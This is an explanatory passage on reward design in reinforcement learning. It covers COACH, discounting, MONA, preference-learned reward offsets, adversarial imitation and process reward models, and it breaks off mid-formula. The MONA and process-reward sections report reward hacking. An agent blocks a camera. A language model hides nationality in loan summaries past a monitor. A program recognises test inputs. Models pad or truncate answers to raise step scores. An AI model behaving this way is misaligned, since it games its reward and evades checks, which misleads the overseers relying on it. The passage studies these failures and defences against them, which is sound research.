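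MacGlashan and colleagues built an algorithm on this idea and called it COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans). An ordinary *actor-critic* learner has two parts. The actor is a policy with adjustable parameters, and the critic estimates values and tells the actor whether each action turned out better or worse than expected. The critic's message is an estimate of the advantage, so COACH removes the critic and uses the trainer's feedback in its place. Each piece of feedback f changes the policy's parameters θ by

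Δθ = α · f · ∇π(s, a) / π(s, a)

where α sets the size of the change, π(s, a) is the probability of taking action a in state s, and ∇π(s, a) is the direction in which to move the parameters to raise that probability. Praise makes the action more likely, punishment makes it less likely, and silence changes nothing. Dividing by the probability stops actions from gaining an advantage merely because the agent takes them often.

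COACH never adds up predicted future reward, so it has no return that a positive circuit could inflate. The formula also gives some protection against generous feedback. If a trainer adds the same amount to her feedback for every action in a state, the extra changes cancel on average because the action probabilities must still add up to one, but they don't cancel if she adds more for some actions than for others.

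### How COACH performed

MacGlashan and colleagues tested COACH on a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot with a camera, which chose among five actions every 33 milliseconds. One of the researchers trained it by using a games controller to give feedback of +1, +4 or −1. The program applied the feedback to the action taken about 0.2 seconds earlier and, with decreasing weight, to the actions before that. For +1 and −1, the weight halved in about half a second. For +4, it fell so slowly that an action two minutes earlier still received about 70 per cent of the full weight, which allowed the trainer to reward a whole sequence at once.

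The robot learned five behaviours, each in less than two minutes. Three were simple reactions to a pink ball, such as following it or backing away when it was near. The other two combined simpler lessons. In one, the trainer taught the robot to follow the ball, used the ball to lure it to a cylinder, and then gave a reward of +4. Afterwards the robot went to the cylinder without the ball.

TAMER learned the three simple behaviours but failed at the two combined ones, and it tended to forget earlier lessons. The researchers traced this to how TAMER interprets feedback. They first used many rapid rewards to teach the robot to stay still when it saw the ball, then taught it to move forward when it saw the cylinder. When it saw both, it correctly stayed still, but after they rewarded it once for this, it moved forward. TAMER treats each reward as an example of the number it should predict, so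 one weak reward lowered its prediction for staying below its prediction for moving. In COACH, by contrast, any praise for an action makes that action more likely.

This comparison shows how the two algorithms differ but not how well either would serve an ordinary user, because the only trainer was one of COACH's inventors and deliberately used training methods that COACH supports and TAMER does not. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2019) describes Deep COACH, which extends COACH to behaviours learned from raw images in Minecraft.

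MacGlashan and colleagues argued that COACH converges to a local optimum, a policy that no small change would improve, if the feedback equals the advantage. However, Shah, Halpern and colleagues (2021) found in *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* that COACH can behave sub-optimally whether the feedback gives the advantage, the desired policy or ordinary reward. They proposed a variant, E-COACH, and proved that it converges for all three. The proof matters because a designer cannot know in advance which kind of feedback a trainer will give.

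### The trainer has to judge every move

If a trainer gives the maze robot +1 for reaching the water and 0 for everything else, a far-sighted planner that knows the maze and has γ below 1 can work out all 19 moves. A myopic robot learns only the last move. It has no preference at the other 18 steps until the trainer supplies one, and if the route changes, the trainer has to start again. Knox and Stone describe this as forcing the trainer to micromanage.

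To test what agents gain from being far-sighted, they used robots from their continuing-maze experiment that had reached the water five times within 300 steps, so every robot had already learned a good route. In the first test, they started each robot from each of ten cells off the shortest route and gave it 100 steps to reach the water. Robots with higher discount factors succeeded more often, and at γ = 0.99, 18 of 19 robots reached the water from all ten cells.

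In the second test, Knox and Stone blocked the usual route with an obstacle two cells below the water. They also set the predicted reward to zero for the two moves into that cell, since the trainer had never judged what would now happen there. Each robot again had 100 steps.

| Discount factor γ | Successfully trained robots | Reached the water by another route |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.9 | Not reported | 0 |
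| 0.9 | 14 | 1 |
| 0.99 | 19 | 9 |
| 1 | 12 | 1 |

Fisher's exact test gives a p-value of about 0.02 for the difference between γ = 0.9 and γ = 0.99, so chance is an unlikely explanation. But more than half of the robots at γ = 0.99 also failed. The outcome depends heavily on what the trainer rewarded. If she gave +1 for each move along her route and −1 for any other, her feedback specified the route but penalised moving into the water no more than any other wrong move. Participants' accounts of their methods suggest that some trained this way.

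Knox and Stone point out that robots with different discount factors may have had different amounts of experience in the ten test cells. If the far-sighted robots strayed from the route more often during training, their trainers had more chances to correct them there, and the robots could pass the first test without having learned anything about the goal. The same problem could affect the second test, since a robot needs sensible predictions for the cells on its detour. Giving every robot the same recorded feedback and changing only the discount factor would separate the effect of the discount factor from the effect of experience, but the feedback would no longer respond to the robot's own behaviour.

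Knox and Stone say the results raise the "tantalizing prospect" that an agent could learn a far better policy than the one its trainer had in mind. A myopic agent is unlikely to do this because it takes whichever move it expects the trainer to like best.

### MONA: using myopia against reward hacking

Other researchers see a danger in an agent's ability to find strategies that its trainer did not foresee. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) studies *reward hacking*, in which an agent earns high reward through behaviour that its designers would not want if they understood it. It focuses on hacks that take several steps, each of which may look harmless. For example, an agent might interfere with how people check its work, then exploit the faulty check.

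Their method, Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, trains the agent to choose the action with the highest value of

r_I(s, a) + r_A(s, a)

The first term is the immediate reward, and the second is the approval of an overseer, a person or program that estimates how useful the action will be later. Training gives the agent no credit for reward on later steps, so it has no incentive to prepare a hack unless the preparation itself wins approval. An overseer that sees no merit in the preparatory step can therefore discourage the hack without recognising it.

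This division of labour resembles TAMER's, with the person looking ahead and the agent maximising her verdict on each step. Her verdicts also resemble the perfect trainer's scores in the example above. Farquhar and colleagues prove that if approval equals the best possible future return after the action, the myopic agent behaves optimally. If approval reflects what an imperfect expert would achieve, the agent does at least as well as that expert.

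Farquhar and colleagues want to prevent a different failure from goal avoidance. In goal avoidance, a person watching a robot circle in a maze can see that something is wrong, and the problem comes from adding up judgements that may each be reasonable. In the cases Farquhar and colleagues describe, the overseer may never notice a problem, and the reward is wrong because the agent has corrupted it. Myopia helps with both failures because the agent no longer accepts a worse step now for more reward later.

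### The camera and the boxes

One test uses a four-by-four grid with two boxes and a hole in the bottom left corner. The agent is meant to push only one box into the hole. A camera points along the bottom row from the right and ends the episode when it detects a box going in. The agent earns 1 for each box in the hole and loses 0.01 per step, and an episode lasts at most 50 steps. The agent can block the camera with one box, which keeps the episode from ending when a box goes in and lets the agent push both boxes into the hole.

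The second box adds 1 to the return, so the hack increases the return if it takes fewer than 100 extra steps, which it always does in a 50-step episode. An agent that finishes properly in 10 steps earns 0.9, while one that blocks the camera and delivers both boxes in 30 steps earns 1.7. As in the maze, the far-sighted agent gains by delaying an ending that would cut off further reward. Here, though, it does this by blocking the camera, and it gains nothing more once both boxes are in the hole.

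Farquhar and colleagues varied how many steps ahead the agent optimised, from 1 to 50. They simulated the overseer's approval by calculating how good each position was for an agent that pushes in only one box. With accurate approval, the agent that optimised a single step pushed in one box and did not block the camera. Agents that optimised over more steps blocked it more often. When the researchers added random errors to the approval, agents needed to look further ahead to do the task well, but even with large errors, agents with some settings performed well without blocking the camera.

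When the comparison was repeated with neural networks, averaging ten training runs for each method, ordinary training converged on the hack and MONA converged on the intended behaviour. In another test, the agent always blocked the camera at the start, and training with MONA stopped it from doing so. MONA can therefore remove the hack as well as keep an agent from discovering it. However, the simulated overseer's approval came from a policy that already performed the task as intended, which gives MONA information that a real overseer might not have.

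### What MONA gives up

An agent trained with MONA will usually earn less of the measured reward than one trained ordinarily. In one test, a language model rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected it from the rewritten text alone. A correct decision earned 1 and a wrong one −1. Farquhar and colleagues constructed the data so that nationality always predicted the "correct" decision, while income and expenses predicted it 70 per cent of the time. The best possible average reward without using nationality was therefore 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

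MONA scored about 0.4. Ordinary training scored higher, but the model earned the extra reward in a way nobody wanted, by learning to convey nationality through the tone of its summaries. A monitoring program did not detect this. When the researchers changed only the stated nationality, the ordinary model's score fell sharply and MONA's did not.

In other tasks, MONA would reduce performance. AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol, played a move in their second game that experts first took for a mistake and later called brilliant. An overseer judging that move in advance would probably have rejected it. Farquhar and colleagues therefore recommend MONA for more capable systems whose plans people can no longer check, and not for the systems of early 2025, whose hacks they expected developers to detect and correct.

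The protection also depends on how the overseer forms her approval. When the researchers replaced her forecast with the actual decision of a second, fixed language model, the loan summaries began to convey nationality again. The agent had learned to influence that decision, so basing approval on results restored the incentive that myopia had removed.

The effect of MONA, like that of a discount factor, depends on the length of a step. In a programming experiment, the model first wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program itself. MONA removed the incentive to write easy tests in the first step, but it could not stop the model from writing a program in the second step that recognised the test inputs and returned the expected answers. Because MONA cannot prevent a hack that fits within one step, designers have to keep each step small enough for the overseer to judge accurately.

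## The arbitrary zero point of learned reward models

A myopic agent only compares the predicted rewards of its available actions, so shifting the zero point of those rewards doesn't change its behaviour. In an episodic task, the zero point can determine whether a far-sighted agent gets more total reward by continuing or by stopping. A trainer who gives feedback by pressing keys provides at least a rough zero point, because the program can count silence as 0, but people who only say which of two behaviours they prefer don't provide one.

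### Why comparisons cannot fix an offset

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, trained agents to play Atari games and move simulated robots without showing them the score. Instead, people watched pairs of clips of the agent, each one to two seconds long, and chose the clip in which better things happened. A neural network learned from these choices to predict a reward r̂ for every step. Christiano and colleagues assumed that a person chooses clip 1 over clip 2 with probability

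P(1 over 2) = exp(Σ₁ r̂) / [exp(Σ₁ r̂) + exp(Σ₂ r̂)]

where Σ₁ r̂ and Σ₂ r̂ are the total predicted rewards of the two clips. Only the difference between the totals affects this probability. They compare it to Elo ratings in chess, where the gap between two players' ratings predicts who will win. Adding 100 points to every player's rating would not change any prediction.

Suppose the network predicts rewards of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 for the steps of one clip and 0.1, 0.1 and 0.3 for those of another. The totals are 1.5 and 0.5, so the formula gives the first clip a 73 per cent chance of being chosen. Adding 2 to every step would make the totals 7.5 and 6.5, and subtracting 2 would make them −4.5 and −5.5. The chance is 73 per cent in all three cases, so a person's choice fits all three equally well. An offset of b per step adds kb to the total of every clip of k steps, so it cancels when both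 clips have the same length. This is also true if the totals are discounted.

*Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) proves that even an unlimited number of comparisons cannot reveal the offset under this formula. The paper gives the example of a grid in which every step to the goal has a reward of −1. A reward function that gives +1 per step fits the same comparisons, but an agent that maximises it will avoid the goal. Something other than the data, such as the network's starting weights, therefore determines whether the agent prolongs the episode or ends it. In the paper's episodic grid tasks, rewards learned this way performed "catastrophically poorly" without a special correction, whether the preferences came from people or from a simulation.

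### Tasks without visible endings

Christiano and colleagues knew that comparisons do not determine the absolute level of the reward, so they shifted the predicted rewards to have a mean of zero and rescaled them to a constant spread. The choice of zero would have mattered if episodes could have ended early. Average play would have earned zero reward, so an agent would have gained by prolonging the episode if it expected to do better than average, and by ending it if it expected to do worse.

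Christiano and colleagues removed variable-length episodes. The simulated robots' episodes normally ended when the robot fell over, but the researchers replaced this rule with a penalty that the agent had to learn from the comparisons. The Atari games still restarted after a loss, but the agent received no signal that an episode had ended, so it experienced one continuous game. The discount factors were high, at 0.995 for the robots and 0.99 for the games, so an arbitrary offset in the learned reward could have done great damage if episodes had ended in the usual way.

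They give a different reason for the change. The end of an episode reveals something about the task even to an agent that never sees the score, and they wanted human feedback to be the agent's only guidance. Knox and colleagues suspect that fixed-length episodes became common in this field partly because the usual method performs badly without them.

### Partial return and regret

The formula above assumes that people judge a clip by its *partial return*, the sum of the rewards within it. With the logistic function, logistic(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), it becomes

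P(1 over 2) = logistic(Σ₁ r − Σ₂ r)

Knox and colleagues doubt that people judge this way. Suppose an agent is five steps from a goal and every step costs 1. In one clip it takes two steps towards the goal, and in the other, two steps away. Both clips have a partial return of −2, so the formula predicts that people will choose each half the time. Most people would presumably choose the clip in which the agent approaches the goal.

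Knox and colleagues propose that people judge a clip by its *regret*, which measures how far the behaviour falls short of the best possible. The regret of a single step is

V\*(s) − Q\*(s, a) = −A\*(s, a)

Here V\*(s) is the highest return the agent could get from state s, and Q\*(s, a) is the return from taking action a and behaving as well as possible afterwards. A\*(s, a) is the *optimal advantage*. It is zero for the best action in a state and negative for any worse one. The advantage in COACH, by contrast, compares an action with the agent's current behaviour and can be positive. A clip's regret is the sum over its steps, and the probability of choosing clip 1 is

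P(1 over 2) = logistic(regret₂ − regret₁)

In a deterministic task, a clip's regret also equals the value of its first state minus the sum of its partial return and the value of its last state. The agent that walks towards the goal starts at a value of −5, loses 2 and ends at −3, so its regret is 0. The agent that walks away also starts at −5 and loses 2, but it ends at −7, so its regret is 4. The regret model therefore gives the first clip a 98 per cent chance of being preferred.

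Under this model, comparisons do contain information about the offset. If every step had a reward of +1 instead of −1, reaching the goal would be a mistake, and the model would predict different choices. Knox and colleagues prove that unlimited comparisons of this kind are enough to recover a reward function with the same optimal policies as the true one. Only clips containing nothing but optimal actions have zero regret, so the top-ranked clips show which actions are optimal.

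The two models were tested on preferences from Amazon Mechanical Turk workers about a vehicle making deliveries on a grid. The regret model predicted the workers' choices better, and the rewards learned with it tended to produce better behaviour. However, it assumes that people can recognise the best behaviour when they see it, which is more plausible in a small delivery game than in a task they have not mastered.

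### Optimal advantage mistaken for reward

If people judge by regret, a designer who assumes partial return will misinterpret what the network has learned. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward*, point out that both models predict a choice by adding up some function over the steps of each clip and comparing the totals. Training finds whatever function fits the choices. That function approximates the reward if the choices reflect partial return, and the optimal advantage if they reflect regret.

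Using the optimal advantage as a reward would be harmless if the network learned it exactly. Knox and colleagues prove a more general theorem about any reward function for which the highest reward available in every state is exactly 0. No sequence of actions can then earn a total above 0, and an agent that always takes the best-rewarded action earns exactly 0. Every state therefore has an optimal value of 0, and

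Q\*(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ × 0 = r(s, a)

If the highest reward available in every state is zero, the optimal value of every state is also zero. The discount factor γ then multiplies zero, so the action with the highest immediate reward also has the highest return at any γ, and myopic and far-sighted agents have the same optimal policies. The optimal advantage function meets this condition by definition.

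The theorem also gives a way to repair the perfect trainer's scores from the discussion of myopic learning, which kept a far-sighted agent stepping back and forth beside the goal. If we subtract the best score in each cell from all the scores in that cell, entering the goal scores 0 instead of 10, stepping back scores −1.9 instead of 8.1, and stepping forward again scores 0 instead of 9. Each loop now loses 1.9, so the agent enters the goal.

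Knox and colleagues note that potential-based shaping produces the optimal advantage when each state's potential is its optimal value. Such a reward makes learning easier, because the reward for a step already shows how good the step is. In 100 simulated tasks, a Q-learning agent learned faster from an approximate advantage, fitted to 100,000 error-free preferences, than from the true reward. But an agent that already has the advantage does not need to learn values, because it can take the action with the highest advantage.

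### When the best action is not worth exactly zero

A learned approximation will rarely have a maximum of exactly 0 in every state. If people judge by regret but the network uses the partial-return formula, adding a constant to its output still does not change how well it fits the data.

The effect depends on the loops in the task. Without discounting, a single loop with positive total reward is enough to keep the agent from ending the episode. If every loop has a negative total, the agent will always end the episode, because continuing would accumulate unlimited negative reward. Discounting weakens both effects.

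How large the error has to be depends on the task. In the grid where every step has a reward of −1, a loop of k steps lowers the return by k, so a constant error makes looping worthwhile only if it exceeds 1 per step. A small negative error can be more dangerous in a task that should go on indefinitely, such as balancing. If the best action has a learned reward of −0.1 instead of 0 in every state, balancing forever has a return of −10 at γ = 0.99, and the agent will prefer to fall unless the learned penalty for falling is greater than 10.

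Knox and colleagues tested this with two agents. A greedy agent took the action with the highest learned value, while a far-sighted agent treated the same values as rewards and maximised their sum. If some loop had a positive total, they expected the far-sighted agent to do worse than the greedy one in tasks that should end and at least as well in tasks that should continue. If every loop had a negative total, they expected the reverse.

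The experiment used 90 small grid tasks, with training sets of 10, 100 or 1,000 simulated preferences, clips of one or two steps, and preferences with or without random errors, for a total of 1,080 runs. The two agents performed equally well in 1,005 of them. In 73 of the other 75, the best loop correctly predicted which agent would do better. In the remaining two, both agents were close to optimal.

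Mistaking advantage for reward therefore rarely made a difference in these tasks. The preferences came from the regret model itself, so the result is little evidence of how often the mistake would matter with real people. The test was also not fully independent, because the hypothesis came from an analysis of what appear to be the same 90 small grid tasks. Knox and colleagues add that nobody yet knows what determines whether the best loop will have a positive total, so a designer cannot tell in advance whether the agent will favour looping or ending the episode.

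### Showing what happens after the end

One correction is to subtract the highest learned value in each state, so that the maximum in every state is 0. With this change, the two agents performed identically in all 90 tasks. Knox and colleagues still advise against it, because it is safe only if people judge by regret. If they judge by partial return in a maze where every move has a reward of -1, the subtraction changes every move's reward to 0, and the agent no longer has a reason to reach the goal.

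One way to learn where a reward model's zero point should be is to include what happens after an episode ends in the clips being compared. If an agent reaches the goal before a clip is over, the remaining steps are in the terminal state, each with a reward fixed at 0. Suppose one clip has three ordinary steps, while in another the agent reaches the goal on the first step and spends the next two in the terminal state. Adding an offset b to the reward for each ordinary step adds 3b to the first clip's total but only b to the second's. The offset no longer cancels, so the comparisons contain evidence about it.

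If people judge by regret and both clips contain only best actions, they will prefer neither. The network can match this only if three best actions have the same total as one, so each must be worth about 0.

In 30 grid tasks with three-step clips, including these extra steps moved the highest learned value in each state closer to 0 for every size of training set (p < 10⁻⁷). Larger training sets moved it even closer, but it never reached 0. Including the extra steps greatly improved the far-sighted agent and made no noticeable difference to the greedy one, as expected.

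The method requires people to judge moments when nothing happens, and the instructions they receive could affect their judgments. Christiano and colleagues told their Atari judges to treat the time after a death as average play. A designer who gave the same instruction and fixed the reward at 0 after an episode ends would set the zero point at average play, whereas the regret model sets it at the best play.

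The extra steps also cannot solve every case if people judge by partial return and never make mistakes. Suppose quitting takes one step and costs 1.5, while the proper route takes two steps. The route is better if each of its steps costs 0.5, but quitting is better if each costs 1. In both cases, people comparing single steps would rank a step on the route above quitting, and a step in the terminal state above either, so their choices show only the order of the rewards and not their size. Knox and colleagues used a similar example in 2022 to show that error-free preferences can be less informative than preferences with some randomness, because the frequency of mistakes shows how close two options are.

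### Teaching people to compare in a particular way

Designers could also try to make people's judgements fit the model. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025) tested three ways of doing this in the delivery game. The researchers taught every participant the game's true reward so that they could check the participants' choices against it, but withheld it from the learning program.

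The first experiment displayed each clip's partial return or regret next to it. With 39 to 43 people in each group, both displays moved choices towards the corresponding preference model (p < 0.01), and the learned rewards generally led to near-optimal behaviour more often. This was only a proof of concept, because nobody can calculate these numbers when the reward is unknown.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues then taught people to work out either regret or partial return themselves. Each group had ten people, who each judged 50 pairs. Both kinds of training changed people's choices as intended (p < 0.01). Training in regret also improved the learned rewards, but training in partial return made them worse. They attribute the worse rewards to the partial-return model's inability to identify the reward. If so, making people follow a model more faithfully can make the learned reward worse when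 the model leaves out something the agent needs to know.

When people trained in the delivery game later judged a different game, the partial-return training still affected their choices, but the regret training did not. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect that calculating regret and learning a second game tired people out. Even so, untrained people's choices fitted regret better than trained people's choices fitted partial return. Rewards learned from each trained group led to near-optimal behaviour more often than rewards learned from the untrained group, so it is unclear how closely choices must follow a model for training to be worthwhile.

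Changing only the question had a smaller effect. Asking "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" instead of "Which path do you prefer?" moved choices towards partial return (p < 0.05, with nine people per group). Asking which path reflected better decision-making did not move them significantly towards regret. In a version of the game with random events, a question designed to favour a third model, based on the change in expected return, instead moved people significantly towards regret. These results show that wording can matter, but the groups were too small to show which wording a designer should use.

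### Rewards for passing as an expert

In adversarial imitation learning, the zero point comes from the formula that the designer chooses for turning the discriminator's estimate, D, into a reward. Kostrikov and colleagues discuss three formulas:

| Probability D that the move is the expert's | −log(1 − D) | log D | log D − log(1 − D) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.11 | −2.30 | −2.20 |
| 0.5 | 0.69 | −0.69 | 0 |
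| 0.9 | 2.30 | −0.11 | 2.20 |

The reward formulas −log(1 − D), log D and their sum all give more reward for moves that look more like the expert's, so a myopic agent would behave the same under each of them. A far-sighted agent would not, if ending the episode has a value of zero. It would then favour survival under −log(1 − D), which is never negative, and an early end under log D, which is never positive. The sum can have either sign, and Jena and colleagues call it a *neutral* reward.

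If the agent copied the expert perfectly, the discriminator could only guess, and D would be 0.5 at every step. With a reward of −log(1 − D), the agent would then receive 0.69 per step and could gain more by continuing after the expert would have finished. The discriminator could learn to recognise the extra steps and reduce their reward towards zero, but not below it.

This bias can look like successful learning. Kostrikov and colleagues trained Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot whose episodes end when it falls, with a discriminator fixed at 0.5. The robot had no expert behaviour to learn from and earned the same positive reward whatever it did, but the reward for staying in the episode was enough to teach it not to fall. It reached about a third of the expert's score, more than *behavioural cloning*, which trains an agent to predict the expert's action in each situation.

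### A learned reward for ending, or a neutral formula

Kostrikov and colleagues' solution, Discriminator-Actor-Critic, is to learn a reward for the terminal state as well. They add an extra number to the description of each state, which is 1 if the episode has ended and 0 otherwise, and set all the other numbers to 0 once it has ended. The discriminator can then learn whether being in the terminal state is typical of the expert. If r_end is the resulting reward, the return of the last move is

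r(s, a) + γr_end + γ²r_end + … = r(s, a) + γr_end/(1 − γ)

An offset in the discriminator's reward now also affects the terminal state, so it adds the same amount to every policy's return, as in a continuing task. However, at γ = 0.99 the formula multiplies r_end by 99, so an error of 0.1 changes the value of ending by almost 10. Kostrikov and colleagues found that calculating this value directly was much less stable than letting the agent learn it step by step.

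Discriminator-Actor-Critic was tested on a simulated robot arm that had to reach a block, or push one block next to another, as quickly as possible. People had recorded 600 demonstrations using a virtual reality headset. An agent with the always-positive reward and no terminal reward failed completely, whereas Discriminator-Actor-Critic learned quickly.

Jena and colleagues object that the method treats every ending alike. Once an episode is over, the state description no longer shows whether the agent opened the right door or the wrong one. Only the reward for the last move distinguishes the two endings, and it can be small compared with the value of ending. Suppose the expert's moves and the terminal state each earn 1 per step at γ = 0.99, and the agent can end the episode correctly in five steps or wrongly in one, with no reward for the wrong move. The correct ending has a return of 100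 and the wrong one 99, so a small error could reverse the order.

They recommend the neutral formula with an ordinary terminal value of zero. The table shows how often agents succeeded in their five grid tasks. Each figure comes from three training runs with 20 test episodes each.

| Task | Can end without success | Always positive | Always negative | Learned terminal reward | Neutral |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
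| Reach a goal in an empty room | No | 3% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Fetch a key, unlock a door, reach a goal | No | 0% | 100% | 83% | 100% |
| Open the red door out of four | Yes | 0% | 93% | 26% | 97% |
| Open a red door, then a blue one | Yes | 0% | 83% | 70% | 91% |
| Reach a goal past lava | Yes | 0% | 85% | 76% | 97% |

With a learned terminal reward, agents chose the red door about as often as if they had picked one of the four doors at random, as the objection predicts. The neutral formula did best, but it led the always-negative one by only 4 to 12 percentage points in the last three tasks, and three training runs are too few to draw a strong conclusion from that. Jena and colleagues also used a version of Discriminator-Actor-Critic with a different learning algorithm from the original, which may explain part of its poor performance.

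Jena and colleagues' theoretical argument for the neutral formula assumes that every expert move earns R, that every other move earns −R, and that the agent can already follow the expert. If nine in ten moves are wrong early in training, the agent loses 0.8R per step on average. Ending the episode with one wrong move loses R, which is less than the 1.6R it would lose on average over two more steps. Kostrikov and colleagues' warning that agents may learn to end episodes early therefore still applies when ending is worth zero. They were concerned with tasks like Hopper, where survival matters, while Jena and colleagues tested only tasks with a goal to complete.

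Designers can use both methods together. Kostrikov and colleagues' algorithm already combines the neutral formula with a learned terminal reward, but its description of the terminal state would also need to record how the episode ended.

### Choosing an offset, a terminal value or a fixed length

If the designer can let the task run on after the agent succeeds or fails, fixed-length episodes require the least knowledge of the reward. In an episode of 100 steps, an offset of b adds 100b to every policy's undiscounted return and cannot change which policy is best. The reward for staying at the goal must still be high enough. Suppose arriving earns 10, while circling earns 0.5 per step, or 50 over the whole episode. An agent that arrives on its first step then does better than one that circles only if it earns more than about 0.4 per step at the goal. If the comparisons never included clips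 of an agent resting there, the reward model's estimate of that per-step reward is a guess.

Many real tasks cannot continue after a failure such as a car crash, and a designer who hides the failure from the agent must make sure that the reward model penalises it. Removing episode endings also does not prevent every kind of circling. When Christiano and colleagues trained the reward model for Pong only on comparisons from the start of training, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, and repeated the same volley endlessly. They attribute this to a reward model that had captured only part of the true reward. Changing the zero point would not have added the missing part.

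A terminal value suits tasks that actually end, but it requires knowing how good each ending is. The designer can set the value by hand if the endings are few and easy to tell apart. Learning it needs examples of endings and a description that separates success from failure. Using a single value for all endings can make the agent seek the nearest one. A far-sighted agent also magnifies any error in a reward it expects to receive forever.

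Shifting the whole reward function is the easiest remedy, and it works well if every ending is a success. In the example above, subtracting 1 from each reward is enough to make the agent finish. But if the agent can also fail in one step, with an original reward of 0, failing now has a return of −1. If each step towards the goal also earned 0.5 before the shift, an agent more than 21 steps from the goal would get a higher return by failing than by going there. A larger shift would reduce that distance, while a smaller one might leave another circuit with a positive total reward, and the designer cannot tell which shift is right from comparisons between clips of equal length.

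## Language models: one score at the end or a reward at every step

Developers also train chat models on rewards learned from people's comparisons of answers, which vary in length. In the grid tasks, an arbitrary zero point for the reward and episodes of variable length could make an agent loop or quit. The usual way of training a chat model avoids this because it gives the score only once, at the end of the answer.

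### One score when the answer ends

A language model writes its answer one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time. The state is the question plus everything the model has written so far, an action is the choice of the next token, and the episode ends when the model finishes its answer. Knox and colleagues describe how OpenAI trained InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, in this setting. The reward was 0 for every token except the last, which received the reward model's score for the whole answer.

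With γ = 1, the return of an answer is its score, whether it has 50 tokens or 500. An offset in the reward model raises the return of every answer by the same amount, so it doesn't change which answer is best. Adding a sentence increases the return only if it increases the score.

Discounting would make length matter again. At γ = 0.999, a score of 1 is worth about 0.82 at the start of a 200-token answer and 0.37 at the start of a 1,000-token answer. A score of −1 is worth −0.82 and −0.37, so the model would gain by keeping good answers short and making bad ones longer. The choice of zero point would then affect length, because it determines which scores are positive and which are negative.

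A model trained with a single score may still write too much, because the reward model may score longer answers higher. If the people who made the comparisons mistook detail for quality, even a learner that maximised only the immediate reward for a whole answer would choose a padded one. Changing the discount factor or the zero point does not correct this bias. A developer can check for it by scoring an answer before and after padding it. The reward model is biased towards length if the single score rises. When rewards are given at every step, and only the total rises while each step scores the same as before, the problem comes from adding up the rewards.

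### Treating each reply as a separate task

A conversation usually has several replies, and each one affects what the user asks next. Developers tend to score each reply on its own and train the model to maximise that score. Knox and colleagues point out that this amounts to setting γ = 0 across the conversation. They describe the tokens in a reply as steps in choosing one large action, since the user responds only to the complete reply. Training can account for a token's effect hundreds of tokens later in the same reply, but it ignores the effect on later replies.

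Suppose one full reply would score 1 and end the conversation, while four partial replies would score 0.7 each. If each reply is scored separately, the full reply is best. If the developer added up the scores at γ = 1, the partial replies would total 2.8, and training would favour keeping the user asking. Myopia across replies removes this incentive, but a clarifying question then receives only the reward model's score for the question itself. That score has to include the question's expected benefits, as the overseer's does in MONA.

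Knox and colleagues call the choice of γ = 0 unexplained, because a designer who learns a reward for a task with several steps would normally add up the reward across those steps. The comparisons cannot show which discount factor to use, because the usual formula gives the same reward model at every discount factor when each clip is a single reply.

Their own explanation is that people judge replies by regret, so the reward model has learned the optimal advantage, for which the discount factor makes no difference. The developer could then run the same code and get the same chat model without assuming that future replies don't matter. This would justify the practice only if people can tell which reply is best for the rest of the conversation. It also doesn't show that developers could safely add up existing reward models' scores, because small errors in a learned advantage can still favour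 prolonging or ending a task.

### Rewarding every step

It is hard to tell from a single score which step of a long calculation went wrong, so developers have trained *process reward models*, which score each step of an answer. Developers first found these models useful for choosing among finished answers, which they usually compared by their lowest-scoring step. In reinforcement learning, however, the standard return is the sum of the rewards, so a model trained on step scores can get a higher return by adding steps.

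Suppose a process reward model gives 0.9 to a correct step and 0.1 to a wrong one, and γ = 1. The table compares a five-step answer with a version padded with correct but unnecessary steps.

| Answer | Sum | Mean | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 correct steps | 4.5 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Padded to 20 correct steps | 18 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 5 steps, one of them wrong | 3.7 | 0.74 | 0.1 |
| Padded to 20 steps, one of them wrong | 17.2 | 0.86 | 0.1 |

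If the step rewards are summed, the padded wrong answer earns almost four times as much as the short correct one, and a bonus of 1 for a correct final answer would hardly matter. Averaging removes the gain from padding a correct answer, but padding a wrong answer still raises its score by diluting the mistake. Using the lowest step reward as the score prevents this, because padding cannot raise the minimum.

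This is close to the positive circuits problem, but the model repeats a kind of step rather than a loop of states. A written answer never returns to an earlier state, because the state includes everything already written. Every answer also has a maximum length, so the total reward stays finite at γ = 1. However, a model that could fit 100 such steps into the limit would earn 90, compared with 4.5 for finishing in five.

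The source of the reward differs too. A live trainer may praise a robot to encourage it, whereas a process reward model can give mostly positive scores because most steps in a competent answer are correct. Developers often keep this model fixed during training, so its scores for padding do not fall over time as a person's might. The language model also produces thousands of answers, which gives it many chances to find steps that the process reward model overrates.

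### Models that think and never solve

Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, compared summing step rewards with PURE, their method based on the minimum step reward. They trained a process reward model on PRM800K, a set of solutions in which people had marked each step as right or wrong. They then used it to train three of Alibaba's open Qwen models on about 8,000 competition mathematics problems.

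Summing step rewards can mislead training, as one nine-step answer shows. The first three steps plan the solution and the other six carry it out, with mistakes. The process reward model gave positive scores to the planning and negative scores to the mistakes. Each step's return is its own reward plus the rewards of all later steps. The three planning steps had returns of 2.54, 1.57 and 0.82, while all six solution steps had negative returns, so training on these returns makes planning more likely and solving less likely. Stopping after the plan would have earned a total reward of 2.71, compared with 2.54 for the whole answer.

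Here the model gets more reward by stopping before the steps where it is likely to lose reward, while in the padding example it gets more by continuing. In both cases, the reward for steps toward the goal can outweigh the incentive to reach it.

To approximate the minimum, PURE multiplies each step's reward rᵢ by a weight that is larger for worse steps:

rᵢ\* = rᵢ · exp(−rᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(−rⱼ/T)

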